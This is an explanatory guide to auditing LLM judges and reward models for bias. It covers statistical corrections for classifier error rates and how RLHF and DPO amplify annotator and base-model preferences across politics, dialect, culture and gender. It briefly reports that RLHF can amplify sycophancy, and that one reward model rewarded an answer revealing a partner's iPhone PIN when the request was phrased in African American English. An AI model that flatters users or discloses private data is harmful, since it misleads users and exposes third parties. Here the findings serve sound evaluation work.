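| Acceptable answers | 860 | 900 |
| Acceptable answers flagged | 34 | 108 |
| All answers flagged | 146 | 188 |
| Measured rate | 14.6% | 18.8% |

Y is the better model, but it looks worse by about four points. The classifier labels about 90% of the answers correctly, so nobody would notice the problem from its overall accuracy. The false positive rate has a large effect because most answers are acceptable, so the classifier has many chances to flag one wrongly. Even a false positive rate of 7.4% on Y would make the two models tie.

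Scorers make more errors on some models' outputs than on others. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 mini labelled 7,838 texts written by several language models as hateful or not. It matched the human labels on 86.4% of them, but the mismatch rate varied with the model that wrote the text. The most common error was flagging a text that people had not considered hateful.

Some researchers check their rankings by flipping a share of the judge's labels at random. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety test covering several countries, reports 1,000 such simulations. The rankings stayed stable, but the paper acknowledges that this does not rule out systematic bias. If an auditor flipped X's and Y's labels at the same rate, the false gap between them would shrink but keep its direction, so the wrong ranking would look stable.

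### Reversing the formula

If the auditor knows both error rates, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \text{false positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false positive rate}}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who wrote a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For X it gives (14.64 − 4) / (80 − 4), or 14%. For Y it gives (18.8 − 12) / (80 − 12), or 10%, so the models are back in the right order.

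The bottom of the fraction is called Youden's J. It measures how much more often the scorer flags one-sided answers than acceptable ones, and here it is 0.76 for X and 0.68 for Y. Because the correction divides by J, it magnifies any mistake in the measured rate. A one-point mistake becomes 1.3 points when J is 0.76 and five points when J is 0.20. When J is zero, the scorer flags both kinds of answer equally often and no correction is possible.

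The correction can also produce impossible results. If the measured rate for Y were 11%, below its false positive rate of 12%, the formula would give −1.5%. Software usually reports this as zero. The auditor should also look at the figure before it is changed to zero, since a clearly negative one suggests that the error rates came from answers unlike those being scored.

### Measuring the errors separately for each model

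To use fewer human labels, an auditor might estimate a single false positive rate from both models' answers and apply it to each model. With equal numbers of answers from X and Y, the pooled rate is about 8%. The correction then gives 9.2% for X, from (14.64 − 8) / (80 − 8), and 15% for Y, from (18.8 − 8) / (80 − 8).

The models are still in the wrong order, and the false gap has grown from 4.2 points to 5.8. When the correction uses the same error rates for every model, it only divides the measured gap by J, which cannot reverse it. An auditor who compares models therefore has to measure the error rates separately for each one.

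*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a reversal like this in real data. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice biology questions. As the judge, Mistral Large read their reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. An answer key provided the correct answers.

| Share of biology answers that were correct | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
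|---|---|---|
| According to the answer key | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| According to the judge | 69.9% | 82.6% |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates for both | 24.4% | 57.7% |

The judge recognised 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Using Qwen's error rates for both models widened a false gap between them from 13 points to 33. When Fiedler used separate error rates, the range for Gemma's accuracy ran from 0% to 100%. That range is uninformative but justified, because J for Gemma was only about 0.09, meaning the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

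Pooling the error rates of two models can distort a comparison even when the rates don't differ significantly. On mathematics questions, the difference in J between the two models was small enough to be chance, and their true accuracies were within 0.3 points of each other. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the margin of error excluded a tie.

The measured gap between two models can also be correct when the rates behind it are wrong. On law questions, the same judge put both models' accuracy at about 70%, when it was really about a third. The measured gap was 2.5 points, close to the true gap of 2.6, and Fiedler attributes this match to luck.

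Error rates also differ between scorers. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle human rights, found that as scorers, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses, while ChatGPT did the opposite. Fanar's safety filter also made it refuse to judge many of the worst responses, and leaving those out would make a chatbot look safer than it is. An auditor therefore cannot apply one scorer's error rates to another, or keep using old rates after the developer retrains the scorer.

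An audit needs more labels to detect a smaller difference. The sample-size formula for subgroup studies gives about 180 acceptable answers from each model to detect a difference between false positive rates of 4% and 12%. Detecting the difference between 4% and 7.4%, at which X and Y would tie, takes about 730.

### Prediction-powered inference

A second method corrects the measured rate without estimating sensitivity or the false positive rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe it for any quantity that a machine-learning system can predict cheaply and people can measure at greater cost. For model Y, it could work like this:

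1. Run the classifier on all 10,000 of Y's answers. It flags 18.8% of them.
2. Draw 500 of the answers at random and have people label them without seeing the classifier's labels. By chance, this sample contains slightly more one-sided answers than usual, and people flag 60, or 12%.
3. Compare the two sets of labels. In the sample, the classifier has missed 12 answers that people flagged and flagged 53 that people accepted.
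4. Count each miss as +1, each false flag as −1 and each match as 0. The average human-minus-classifier difference is (12 − 53) / 500, or −8.2 percentage points.
5. Add this to the classifier's rate for all the answers: 18.8 − 8.2 = 10.6%.

The human labels alone would have given 12%, further from the true 10%. The classifier flagged 20.2% of the sample but 18.8% of all the answers, which suggests that the sample was slightly more one-sided than the rest. The method adjusts the estimate for this difference. The auditor then repeats the steps on a separate sample of X's answers.

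The method makes no assumption about the classifier's accuracy, but it makes two about the sample. First, the labelled answers must come from the same population as the answers being scored, which random sampling ensures. Second, the classifier must be independent of the labelled answers. If a developer adjusts a judge's prompt until it matches the 500 labels, the average difference will be too small, and the auditor will need a fresh sample.

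The margin of error combines the uncertainty from both sets of answers:

$$\text{margin} = 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of the differences}}{\text{answers labelled by hand}} + \frac{\text{variance of the classifier's labels}}{\text{answers scored}}}$$

Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is. With thousands of scored answers, the second term is tiny, so the margin depends mainly on how often people and the classifier disagree and how many answers people have labelled. Halving the margin takes about four times as many human labels.

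If the classifier is poor, this margin can be wider than the one from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses the problem with an adjustable weight, λ:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{human rate in sample} + \lambda \times (\text{classifier's rate overall} - \text{classifier's rate in sample})$$

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the classifier. The procedure sets the weight that makes the margin smallest, so a less accurate classifier has less influence.

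The table shows the margins to expect for X and Y, in percentage points, with 10,000 scored answers and 500 human labels per model. The true gap is 4 points.

| Method | Rate for X | Rate for Y | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | ±0.7 | ±0.8 | ±1.0 |
| Human labels alone | ±3.0 | ±2.6 | ±4.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | ±2.9 | ±4.4 | ±5.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.3 | ±3.1 | ±3.9 |
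| PPI++ | ±2.1 | ±2.3 | ±3.1 |

The raw scores have by far the smallest margin but give the only wrong ranking. PPI++ is the most precise of the corrections, and 500 labels used this way give about the same precision as 850 used alone. For Y, on which the classifier makes many errors, both Rogan-Gladen and the original prediction-powered method are less precise than using the labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found that prediction-powered methods were more precise than Rogan-Gladen across a wide range of settings.

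PPI++ did less well in Fiedler's biology test. It ranked the models correctly but estimated Gemma's lead at 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8, and most of its ranges excluded the true value. Fiedler split the questions into labelled and unlabelled sets only once, so an unlucky split may partly explain these errors.

### Using labels from a different set of answers

Auditors often have an older labelled set that is not a random sample. Suppose someone built one from Y's answers and chose them so that half were one-sided, to get enough examples of each kind. The classifier still flags 80% of the one-sided answers and 12% of the rest, so it flags 46% of the set, while people flag 50%. Prediction-powered inference would add the 4-point difference to 18.8% and give 22.8%, more than twice the true rate. Rogan-Gladen would still give 10%, because the only figures it takes from the labelled set are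 the 80% and 12% rates.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend Rogan-Gladen for this reason. Their argument holds only if the judge's error rates are the same in both sets of answers. They acknowledge that the rates may differ if answer length or style affects the judge, as Y's style does in the example. In that case, the auditor can estimate separate error rates for short and long answers, correct each group, and combine the results.

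They tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous chatbots gave the better answer. LLM judges chose between the same pairs of answers, and the researchers used 10% of the pairs to estimate each judge's error rates. Averaged over 100 random divisions of the data, the correction brought the errors in six chatbots' win rates close to zero. The ranges contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

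The correction had mixed effects on rankings. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores never reproduced the full human ranking of the six chatbots, while the corrected scores reproduced it in 37% of the divisions. With GPT-4.1, the raw scores reproduced it in 86% and the corrected scores in only 46%. GPT-4.1's raw ranking was already good, and error rates estimated from so few labels added more noise than the correction removed. When the researchers used 40% of the pairs to estimate the error rates, the correction raised the share from 61% to 75%.

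Lee and colleagues also asked when a corrected judge is more precise than the same number of human labels used alone. If a judge is equally accurate on both kinds of answer, that accuracy has to be above about 85%. None of the seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1 mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. An auditor who can collect a few hundred labels should therefore also calculate the result from the human labels alone, which may be just as precise and is much easier to explain.

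Correcting scores on a stance scale takes more human-labeled items than correcting yes/no judgments. For a scale from "only pro" to "only con", the auditor has to estimate how often the scorer gives each label to items that humans gave a particular label. With five labels, there are 20 separate error rates to estimate. Lee and colleagues simulated a six-point scale and a judge that overused the middle categories. Of 1,000 items, 50 belonged in the lowest category. The judge put about 40 there, and the correction raised the estimate to about 54. If some labels are rare, the auditor may have to merge them before correcting the scores.

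### Corrections for graded scores

Many judges give grades instead of flags. Dubois and colleagues, whose simulated judges appeared earlier in the discussion of Krippendorff's alpha, analyse grades with a regression, which divides each score into separate effects. In simplified form:

$$\text{score} = \text{baseline} + \text{grader effect} + \text{model effect} + \text{grader-by-model effect}$$

Suppose people and an LLM judge give two models these average grades out of ten:

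| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 7 |
| LLM judge | 5 | 4 |

The judge is one point stricter than people on X and three points stricter on Y. Its average strictness of two points does not affect the ranking. The remaining difference, the grader-by-model effect, reverses the order by raising X's score one point and lowering Y's by one. An auditor who leaves this term out of the regression assumes that the judge is equally strict on both models, which is the same mistake as pooling their error rates.

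The regression can also include terms for the length of an answer, the question and each grader. The auditor can then use one analysis to estimate how good the models are and how biased the judge is, with a margin of error for each. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the method only on simulated data, so their examples show how to detect such biases but not how large they are in practice. In their example of a judge that favours its own company's model, the ranges partly overlapped, and they concluded that more data would be needed.

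Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, use a small labelled sample to fit a curve that converts a judge's grade into the reference grade it usually corresponds to. The curve can also account for answer length. For every other model, the auditor labels about 50 to 200 answers and checks whether the curve's predictions are right on average. If they are not, the auditor should refit the curve for that model or withhold its absolute score.

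The example of X and Y shows how many labels this check needs. Among X's answers, 77% of those the classifier flags and 3% of those it passes are one-sided. Applying these percentages to Y puts its share of one-sided answers at 17% instead of 10%, so Y again looks worse than X. A check with 50 labeled answers from Y would miss this error more than half the time, while a check with 200 would catch it more than 90% of the time.

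Landesberg and Narayan tested their method on five chatbot set-ups, one of them deliberately unhelpful, that answered 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, and the reference grades came from GPT-5. For the other four set-ups, across 50 repetitions, the 95% ranges calculated from the raw grades never contained the true average, while those from the corrected grades contained it about 95% of the time.

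Correcting the grades improved the ranking less, raising the share of chatbot pairs in the right order from 90.9% to 94.4%. The check also flagged the unhelpful chatbot, whose quality the curve overestimated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the check, an evaluator could have published the inflated score, although the chatbot would still have ranked last.

Because GPT-5 supplied the reference grades, the test shows that a cheap model can be made to predict an expensive one's grades, but it gives no evidence that either model agrees with people. For a political or value label, the auditor would need reference grades from people instead.

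In a separate comparison on 9,999 pairs of answers, the method's margin was ±1.5 points and Rogan-Gladen's was ±13.6, partly because Rogan-Gladen reduces each grade to a yes or a no and so treats a judge's 0.51 and 0.99 alike. But when the researchers changed the labelled set from about 51% positive to 30% or 70%, their method was off by 14 points and Rogan-Gladen by less than one. The better choice depends on whether the auditor's labelled set is a random sample.

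Readers need enough information to check whichever method the auditor uses. Fiedler recommends that auditors report the correction they used, whether the models share error rates, and the number of human labels. They should also report the sensitivity, the specificity (100% minus the false positive rate) and J for each model, all with margins of error. If J is low or differs widely between the models, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for a correction that gives a better result.

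### Choosing whose labels to correct towards

All these methods move the scorer's result towards a set of human labels, but they don't determine whose labels to use. In the earlier example of 200 responses, a typical member of group A flagged 20% and a typical member of group B flagged 35%. Correcting towards A's labels will give a rate near 20%, and correcting towards B's will give one near 35%. With enough labels, both results will have narrow margins of error.

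Combining the groups requires choosing weights. If A counts for 80% and B for 20%, as they did among the raters, the rate is 0.80 × 20% + 0.20 × 35%, or 23%. If the groups count equally, it is 27.5%. The 4.5-point difference is larger than the true gap between X and Y, even though neither the scorer nor the annotators made an error.

Annotator carelessness is a different problem that statistics can sometimes help with. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes a correction for annotators' mistakes. It works if the annotators' error rates are known and their mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. The second condition would fail if the annotators and the classifier both misread Y's style.

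The same correction cannot settle a disagreement about values. The auditor would have to decide that A is right before treating B's extra flags as mistakes. Lee and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that people agree or that a rule chosen in advance resolves their disagreements. They suggest that subjective questions may require estimating the spread of human judgments instead of a single rate.

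The weights can also decide which model comes out ahead. Suppose the groups label answers from two models as follows:

| | Flagged by A | Flagged by B | Weighted 80 to 20 | Weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% | 35% | 23.0% | 27.5% |
| Second model | 24% | 26% | 24.4% | 25.0% |

The first model does better if the groups are weighted by size, and the second does better if they are weighted equally. The ranking changes when B's weight reaches about 31%. An evaluator should choose the weights before seeing the results, explain how they fit the claim, and publish that threshold along with each group's rate. Readers who would give B a weight of 25% or 40% can then see which model does better under their weighting.

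## Tracing the bias into reward models

If an evaluator gives two groups of annotators the wrong weights, the published figure is off by a few points, and anyone with the unmerged labels can recalculate it. But building the same weights into a reward model changes the chatbot itself. Training makes the highest-scoring kinds of answer more common, so a mild preference in the reward can become a nearly constant pattern in the trained model's answers.

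### How training amplifies a preference

Developers usually restrain this search. They begin with an existing language model and subtract a penalty from the reward as the trained model's answers become less like the starting model's. The weight of the penalty, β, controls how far the model can move. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, give the formula for the model that best balances reward against penalty. For two possible answers to the same question, it works out as

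$$\text{odds of A over B after training} = \text{odds before training} \times e^{(r(A) - r(B))/\beta}$$

If 70% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of 0.85, the natural logarithm of 70/30. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, the trained model favours A by about 4,800 to 1, so the 30% of people who prefer B would almost never see it.

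| Annotators who prefer A | Reward gap | Odds of A after training, β = 1 | Odds of A after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 1.04 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 1.2 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.5 to 1 | 58 to 1 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 2.3 to 1 | 4,800 to 1 |

With β at 1, the trained model gives the two answers in the same proportions as the annotators chose them. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the ratio between them to the tenth power. The result also depends on the starting model. If it gave B ten times as often as A, a 70% preference for A would still put A ahead by about 480 to 1, but a 55% preference for A would leave B slightly ahead.

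Without any penalty, even a 51% preference for A would lead the model to always give A. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses this example to explain what it calls preference collapse. It proposes a different penalty that makes the trained model reproduce the proportions in the reward, as in the β = 1 column. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the collapse most harms groups under-represented in the preference data.

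Average rewards can be a poor guide to what training will amplify. Suppose balanced answers all score 1.2 and one-sided answers mostly score 1.0, but one in a hundred one-sided answers scores 3. Balanced answers score higher on average. But with β at 0.1, the formula gives those few high-scoring answers so much weight that the trained model's answers would almost always be one-sided. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes the same point about agreeing with the user: a few unusually high scores can reverse the direction of the effect when optimization is strong.

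Real training only approximates the formula, so measuring the effect requires an experiment. Ferrara and colleagues added a signature to the end of each answer in a preference dataset and simulated 60 annotators who, on average, gave women's names a bonus of about 1.0 in reward. An annotator with that bias picks the favoured one of two equally good answers 73% of the time, or at odds of 2.7 to 1. The researchers then trained a small model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on the preference pairs without building a separate reward model. The model signed with women's names half of the time before training and 96% of the time afterward, or at odds of about 27 to 1.

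Leaving out the reward model therefore doesn't avoid the problem. Opposite biases among annotators tend to cancel, so the bias they share is what matters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that labeling conditions could also create a shared bias, and that this bias could plausibly reach the trained model.

### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model can also have biases that its annotators did not have. Developers build it from a pretrained language model, and Christian and colleagues tested how much of the pretrained model's values the reward model retains.

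In their method, exhaustive token search, the researchers ask a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have the reward model score every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary as the answer. Because the search covers every one-token answer, it always finds the highest-scoring one. In an earlier study, the team compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preferences. The model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave its top scores to versions of "Freedom".

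For the 2026 study, the researchers took ten leading reward models from the ranking of RewardBench, a standard test. Six were built on Llama and four on Gemma. To save computing time, they scored only words from two psychological dictionaries in the main comparison. One dictionary sorts words into agency (individual goals, such as success) and communion (relationships, such as friendship). The researchers used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

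The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher as answers to "the best thing" than the Gemma reward models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for "the worst thing", as it should if the scores reflect values and not just a tendency to score certain words highly regardless of the question. The differences were medium-sized by the usual statistical convention.

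The preference is relative, because the Llama models also scored communion words such as love and compassion highly. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens in the shared vocabulary, the Gemma models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, such as freedom and opportunity.

The second dictionary covers five moral themes, and its results are harder to interpret. Llama reward models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma ones did, both as answers for the best thing and as answers for the worst. This could simply mean that Llama models assign these words a higher probability in any answer.

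Christian and colleagues found the same split between agency and communion in the probabilities that the underlying language models assign to these words, including in versions that had only been pretrained. They also calculated the reward that would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model. In all 21 pairings they tried, that reward favoured "Freedom" over "Love", and the gap mostly grew with model size.

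To rule out differences in training, the team trained its own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings, repeating the full token search every 1,000 steps. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed at first but levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. On a second dataset, the team varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. The gap depended on the number of pairs but little on their source, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate it.

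A reward model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did, and training on 100,000 pairs did not close its gap with either of the others. Llama and Gemma reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. That team's training method preserves the base model's ability to generate text. This may also preserve the base model's values, but Christian and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

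These results come from one-word answers and may not hold for full replies. A reward model may rank "freedom" above "love" and still score two full answers about migration correctly. The earlier study found similar patterns in answers of two and nine tokens, but these are still far shorter than a normal reply. Different base models also split text into different tokens, which complicates the comparison. The findings concern the scores of reward models, not the behaviour of chatbots trained with them.

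The main lesson for auditors is that two reward models trained on the same labels from the same annotators can still reward different values. The bias can get worse if a developer builds the chatbot and its reward model from the same model family, because both may favor the same values and the formula multiplies the two effects.

### Politics

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested whether developers can avoid political bias by rewarding only truth. It used 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. GPT-3.5 wrote the statements, with instructions to match their style and length.

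Three openly available reward models, all trained on ordinary human preferences, gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The researchers then trained their own reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using four sets of facts (three existing collections and one that language models generated) and three sizes of the Pythia base model. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still favoured left-leaning statements, and larger models usually did so more strongly.

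Political content in the training data does not explain this lean, because Fulay and colleagues removed it before training. They had found it in about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others. They also checked whether wording could explain the lean, for example if false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often. A simple model that only counted short word sequences showed a similar lean on the generated facts, but no clear pattern on the other three datasets. Christian and colleagues' findings make the base model a plausible source, but Fulay and colleagues left the question open.

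The direction of the bias depended on the topic. Both sets of reward models favoured the left on climate, energy and labour unions, and the right on taxation. The truth-trained ones also favoured the right on the death penalty. Testing the models only on taxation would have suggested that they leaned right overall.

The paired statements may differ in hostility as well as politics, which an auditor should avoid. In one pair, the left-leaning statement calls for equal rights for LGBTQ+ people, while the right-leaning one says that such rights undermine traditional values. A reward model might score the second lower for its hostility rather than its politics. An auditor could better separate these explanations with mirrored texts of equal force, like those used to test graders of political slant.

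### Dialect

Toxicity labels can penalise African American English. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) looked in 17 reward models for a similar bias against the dialect, which they call African American Language. They translated 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, and the preferred and rejected answers to each, into the dialect using rules that its speakers had checked.

All 17 reward models picked the preferred answer less often after translation. The average drop was 4 percentage points and the largest was 7, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly gave a refusal the higher score when the user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English. But when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it gave the higher score to an answer that revealed a PIN.

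All 17 models also scored the translated answers lower than the originals, but the evidence that they penalise the dialect itself is mixed. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models significantly preferred the standard English version and nine the African American English version. The translation rules may have produced awkward text that a reward model could reasonably score lower. Speakers of the dialect rated part of the translation method 4.7 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.0 for sounding natural. The human-written texts are also limited as evidence because most were tweets and none came with a prompt.

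When the prompt was in African American Language, every reward model scored a reply in standard English higher than one in the user's dialect. Training on such scores would discourage a chatbot from replying in that dialect. Whether that is a fault depends on what users want, so an auditor should ask speakers of the dialect before calling this preference a bias. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that did not.

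The lower accuracy needs no such judgment, because an answer that reveals a PIN is wrong in any dialect.

### Culture and language

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a test built from 8,576 prompts covering ten cultures, each with its own language. For each prompt, a reward model must pick the one culturally appropriate answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. The best model averaged 76.5%. Of the test's four subjects, safety was the easiest and values the hardest, with large differences between cultures.

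The value questions come from the World Values Survey, and language models wrote the candidate answers. A "correct" answer is therefore closer to what is typical of a country than to what any particular resident believes. Three annotators checked 200 sets for each culture and agreed more than 80% of the time that the answers were suitable.

The researchers also tested why reward models preferred certain answers. In 300 examples from Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, they changed an answer's cultural content but kept its mention of the culture. In other versions, they kept the content but removed the mention, rephrased the answer or changed its language. The best reward models' scores changed most when the content changed. The weaker models' scores changed more with the surface edits, so a chatbot could raise its score by naming a culture even if its answer showed no understanding of it.

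Zhang and colleagues measured consistency across languages by translating answers into ten languages and scoring each version against the original prompt. Consistency varied widely among reward models. The strongest model was fairly consistent when the prompt was in Chinese, while two others leaned towards English.

Some of this inconsistency may be justified. Someone who asks in Spanish probably wants an answer in Spanish, so a German translation deserves a lower score even if its content is identical. But this wouldn't explain a preference for English answers to prompts in other languages. An auditor can separate a preference for answers in the prompt's language from a bias towards particular languages by translating the prompt and answer together and comparing scores across languages.

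### Repairs and their evidence

The simplest way to correct cultural bias is to train the reward model further on preferences from the country concerned. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) refines this approach with a method called SCPO, which compares each local preference with a general reward model's ranking of the same pair. SCPO drops most pairs on which the two agree, since these add no information specific to the country, and then gives less weight to the pairs on which they disagree most.

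For example, at the basic setting, if the general model gives the locally preferred answer a 30% chance of winning, the pair has 0.43 times the weight of a normal pair (30/70). If it gives that answer a 10% chance, the pair has 0.11 times the weight (10/90).

The researchers tested the method on two reward models and seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Israel. The table shows how often, on average, each version agreed with people from the country.

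| Training | OpenAssistant model | Tülu 3 model |
|---|---|---|
| None on local preferences | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| Ordinary training on local preferences | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| SCPO, weighting only | 61.1% | 63.0% |
| SCPO, filtering and weighting | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| SCPO, filtering and weighting, tuned settings | 63.4% | 61.8% |

Ordinary local training produced most of the gain on the older OpenAssistant model, while no version helped much on Tülu 3. Some effects were larger than the averages, such as a gain of nearly 7 points over ordinary training for Mexico with OpenAssistant.

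The averages do not reveal that the weighting reduces the influence of strong disagreements. Oh and colleagues chose this because such disagreements may be annotation errors or extreme views, but they may also be the clearest sign that a country's norms differ. On pairs where local people and the original OpenAssistant model disagreed, ordinary training matched the local people's preference 27% of the time, weighting alone 18%, and weighting with filtering 41%. The researchers do not treat a higher figure as automatically better, so an auditor has to ask which local disagreements the developer meant to keep. The data are only in English, which leaves out many people in Chile, Mexico and Israel.

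A second approach is to build a reward model for cultural judgment from the start. *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) collected about 1,600 written norms and used language models to turn them into everyday situations from 19 cultures. In one, colleagues at a German workplace give someone a farewell gift. The norm is to open it in front of them, but general reward models gave a higher score to an answer that politely suggested opening it later in private.

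Yuan and colleagues tested their reward model by generating 16 answers to each question and keeping the one it scored highest. On a separate test of cultural reasoning, CultureForest, their 4-billion-parameter model achieved an average result of 60.2, compared with 56.9 for random selection. Seven general reward models, including one with 70 billion parameters, all did slightly worse than random selection.

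The paper also reports using the scores to train chatbots. The small Qwen3-4B rose from 56.2 to 57.6 on CultureForest when trained with the cultural reward, but fell to 24.0 with a general one. The paper attributes a much smaller drop elsewhere in its results to badly formatted answers, so formatting may also account for some of this fall. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the cultural reward alone made no difference on this test.

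The "cultural preferences" in this training data are GPT-5.6 Sol's grades of answers against the written norms, not preferences expressed by people in the 19 cultures. The reward model learned from these grades. GPT-5.6 Sol also graded the researchers' own test, so gains on that test partly measure how well the reward model learned to match that grader's judgments. CultureForest provides better evidence than that test. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 compared with 0.70), but an auditor would still want to know whether people from each culture recognise the norms.

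BA-DPO, the method that Ferrara and colleagues propose, corrects for annotators' biases during training. The developer names an attribute that should not affect quality, such as length or the gender of a name. Each annotator k then gets a number, θ, for how strongly they favour it:

$$P(k \text{ prefers A to B}) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B) + \theta_k(a_A - a_B)\big)$$

Here *a* is 1 if an answer has the attribute and 0 if it does not. When both or neither of the answers have it, the extra term disappears and the vote counts as usual. When only one has it, the method can attribute part of the vote to bias instead of quality.

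In the experiment with signatures, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift that ordinary DPO had caused, depending on the attribute and the model. The small model signed with women's names about 55% of the time instead of 96%. BA-DPO did less well with real annotators. In a dataset of votes from 227 people, who tended to prefer longer answers, ordinary DPO made a small model's answers 96 tokens longer, and BA-DPO removed about half of this increase. Removing all of it might have been wrong, since a longer answer is sometimes better.

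The votes alone cannot show how much of the preference for longer answers to remove as bias. If every annotator picks the longer of two answers 73% of the time, length might add 1.0 to an answer's true quality, or it might add nothing and every annotator might have a bias of 1.0 towards length. Both explanations predict the same votes. The data can show that one annotator favours length more than another, but not whether the preference they share is a mistake.

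Someone therefore has to declare what counts as bias, and any attribute that nobody declares stays uncorrected. By default, BA-DPO keeps a declared attribute about as common as it was in the starting model, including any existing bias. The developer can instead set a target, such as equal numbers of women's and men's names. Ferrara and colleagues call this a normative decision and say it should involve the people it affects.

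Political slant is harder to measure than length. A program can count words without error, but it needs a stance classifier to identify which side an answer takes. Any bias in that classifier would pass into the chatbot.

### The order of tests

An auditor can do most of the work without training anything, so it makes sense to begin with the cheapest tests.

1. Ask for the names of the reward model's base model and the chatbot's starting model, the value of β, and the same records about annotators as for any classifier.
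2. Score matched pairs that differ only in politics, dialect, language or a group's name. Report the average gap for each topic and group separately, and read the highest-scoring answers as well.
3. Have people from the groups concerned compare the same pairs without seeing the scores. A gap that matches their preferences may be no error, and one that contradicts them needs an explanation.
4. Look for the source by comparing reward models that share their training data but not their base model.
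5. Test whether the bias changes the answers that a chatbot gives.

In the second step, the auditor should divide each gap by β, because the same gap shifts the odds more when the penalty is weak. With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.05 multiplies the odds by 1.6 and a gap of 0.3 multiplies them by 20. If the developer rescaled rewards before training, as Yuan and colleagues did, the auditor needs the rescaled gap.

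These tests are needed even when a reward model already has an overall bias score or ranks well on benchmarks. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that leading reward models avoided racial and religious stereotypes but preferred gender and occupational ones, and that these tendencies cancelled out in the overall score. A model's rank on standard benchmarks did not predict its gender or occupational bias.

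For the fourth step, auditors can sometimes use existing models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compares reward models from the Skywork family that were trained the same way on different base models, Llama and Qwen. If a gap appears in only one, the base model is the likely cause. If it appears in both, the preference data are a more likely cause, although two base models can share a bias. Repeating the comparison with a random half of the training pairs would show how much the gap varies by chance, but the auditor would have to train those reward models.

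### Confirming that the bias reaches the trained model

The easiest way to confirm the bias is the selection test that Yuan and colleagues used. The auditor has the starting model write 16 answers to each of several hundred prompts and, for each prompt, keeps the answer that the reward model scores highest. If 30% of all the answers favour one side of an issue but 50% of the selected ones do, the reward model is biased toward that side. By the usual sample-size formula, about 90 prompts would be enough to detect a shift that large.

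Measuring the shift requires something other than the reward model, such as blind human labels or a stance classifier with known error rates and a different base model.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether CARB, a test of reward models, predicts how well chatbots do after training. They trained the same chatbot with 17 reward models and compared the results on three cultural tests. A reward model's CARB score accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the chatbots' results, while its score on a general benchmark translated into other languages accounted for less than 10%. GPT-4o judged most of the cultural tests, but the difference suggests that an auditor should test for the particular bias in question and not rely on general accuracy.

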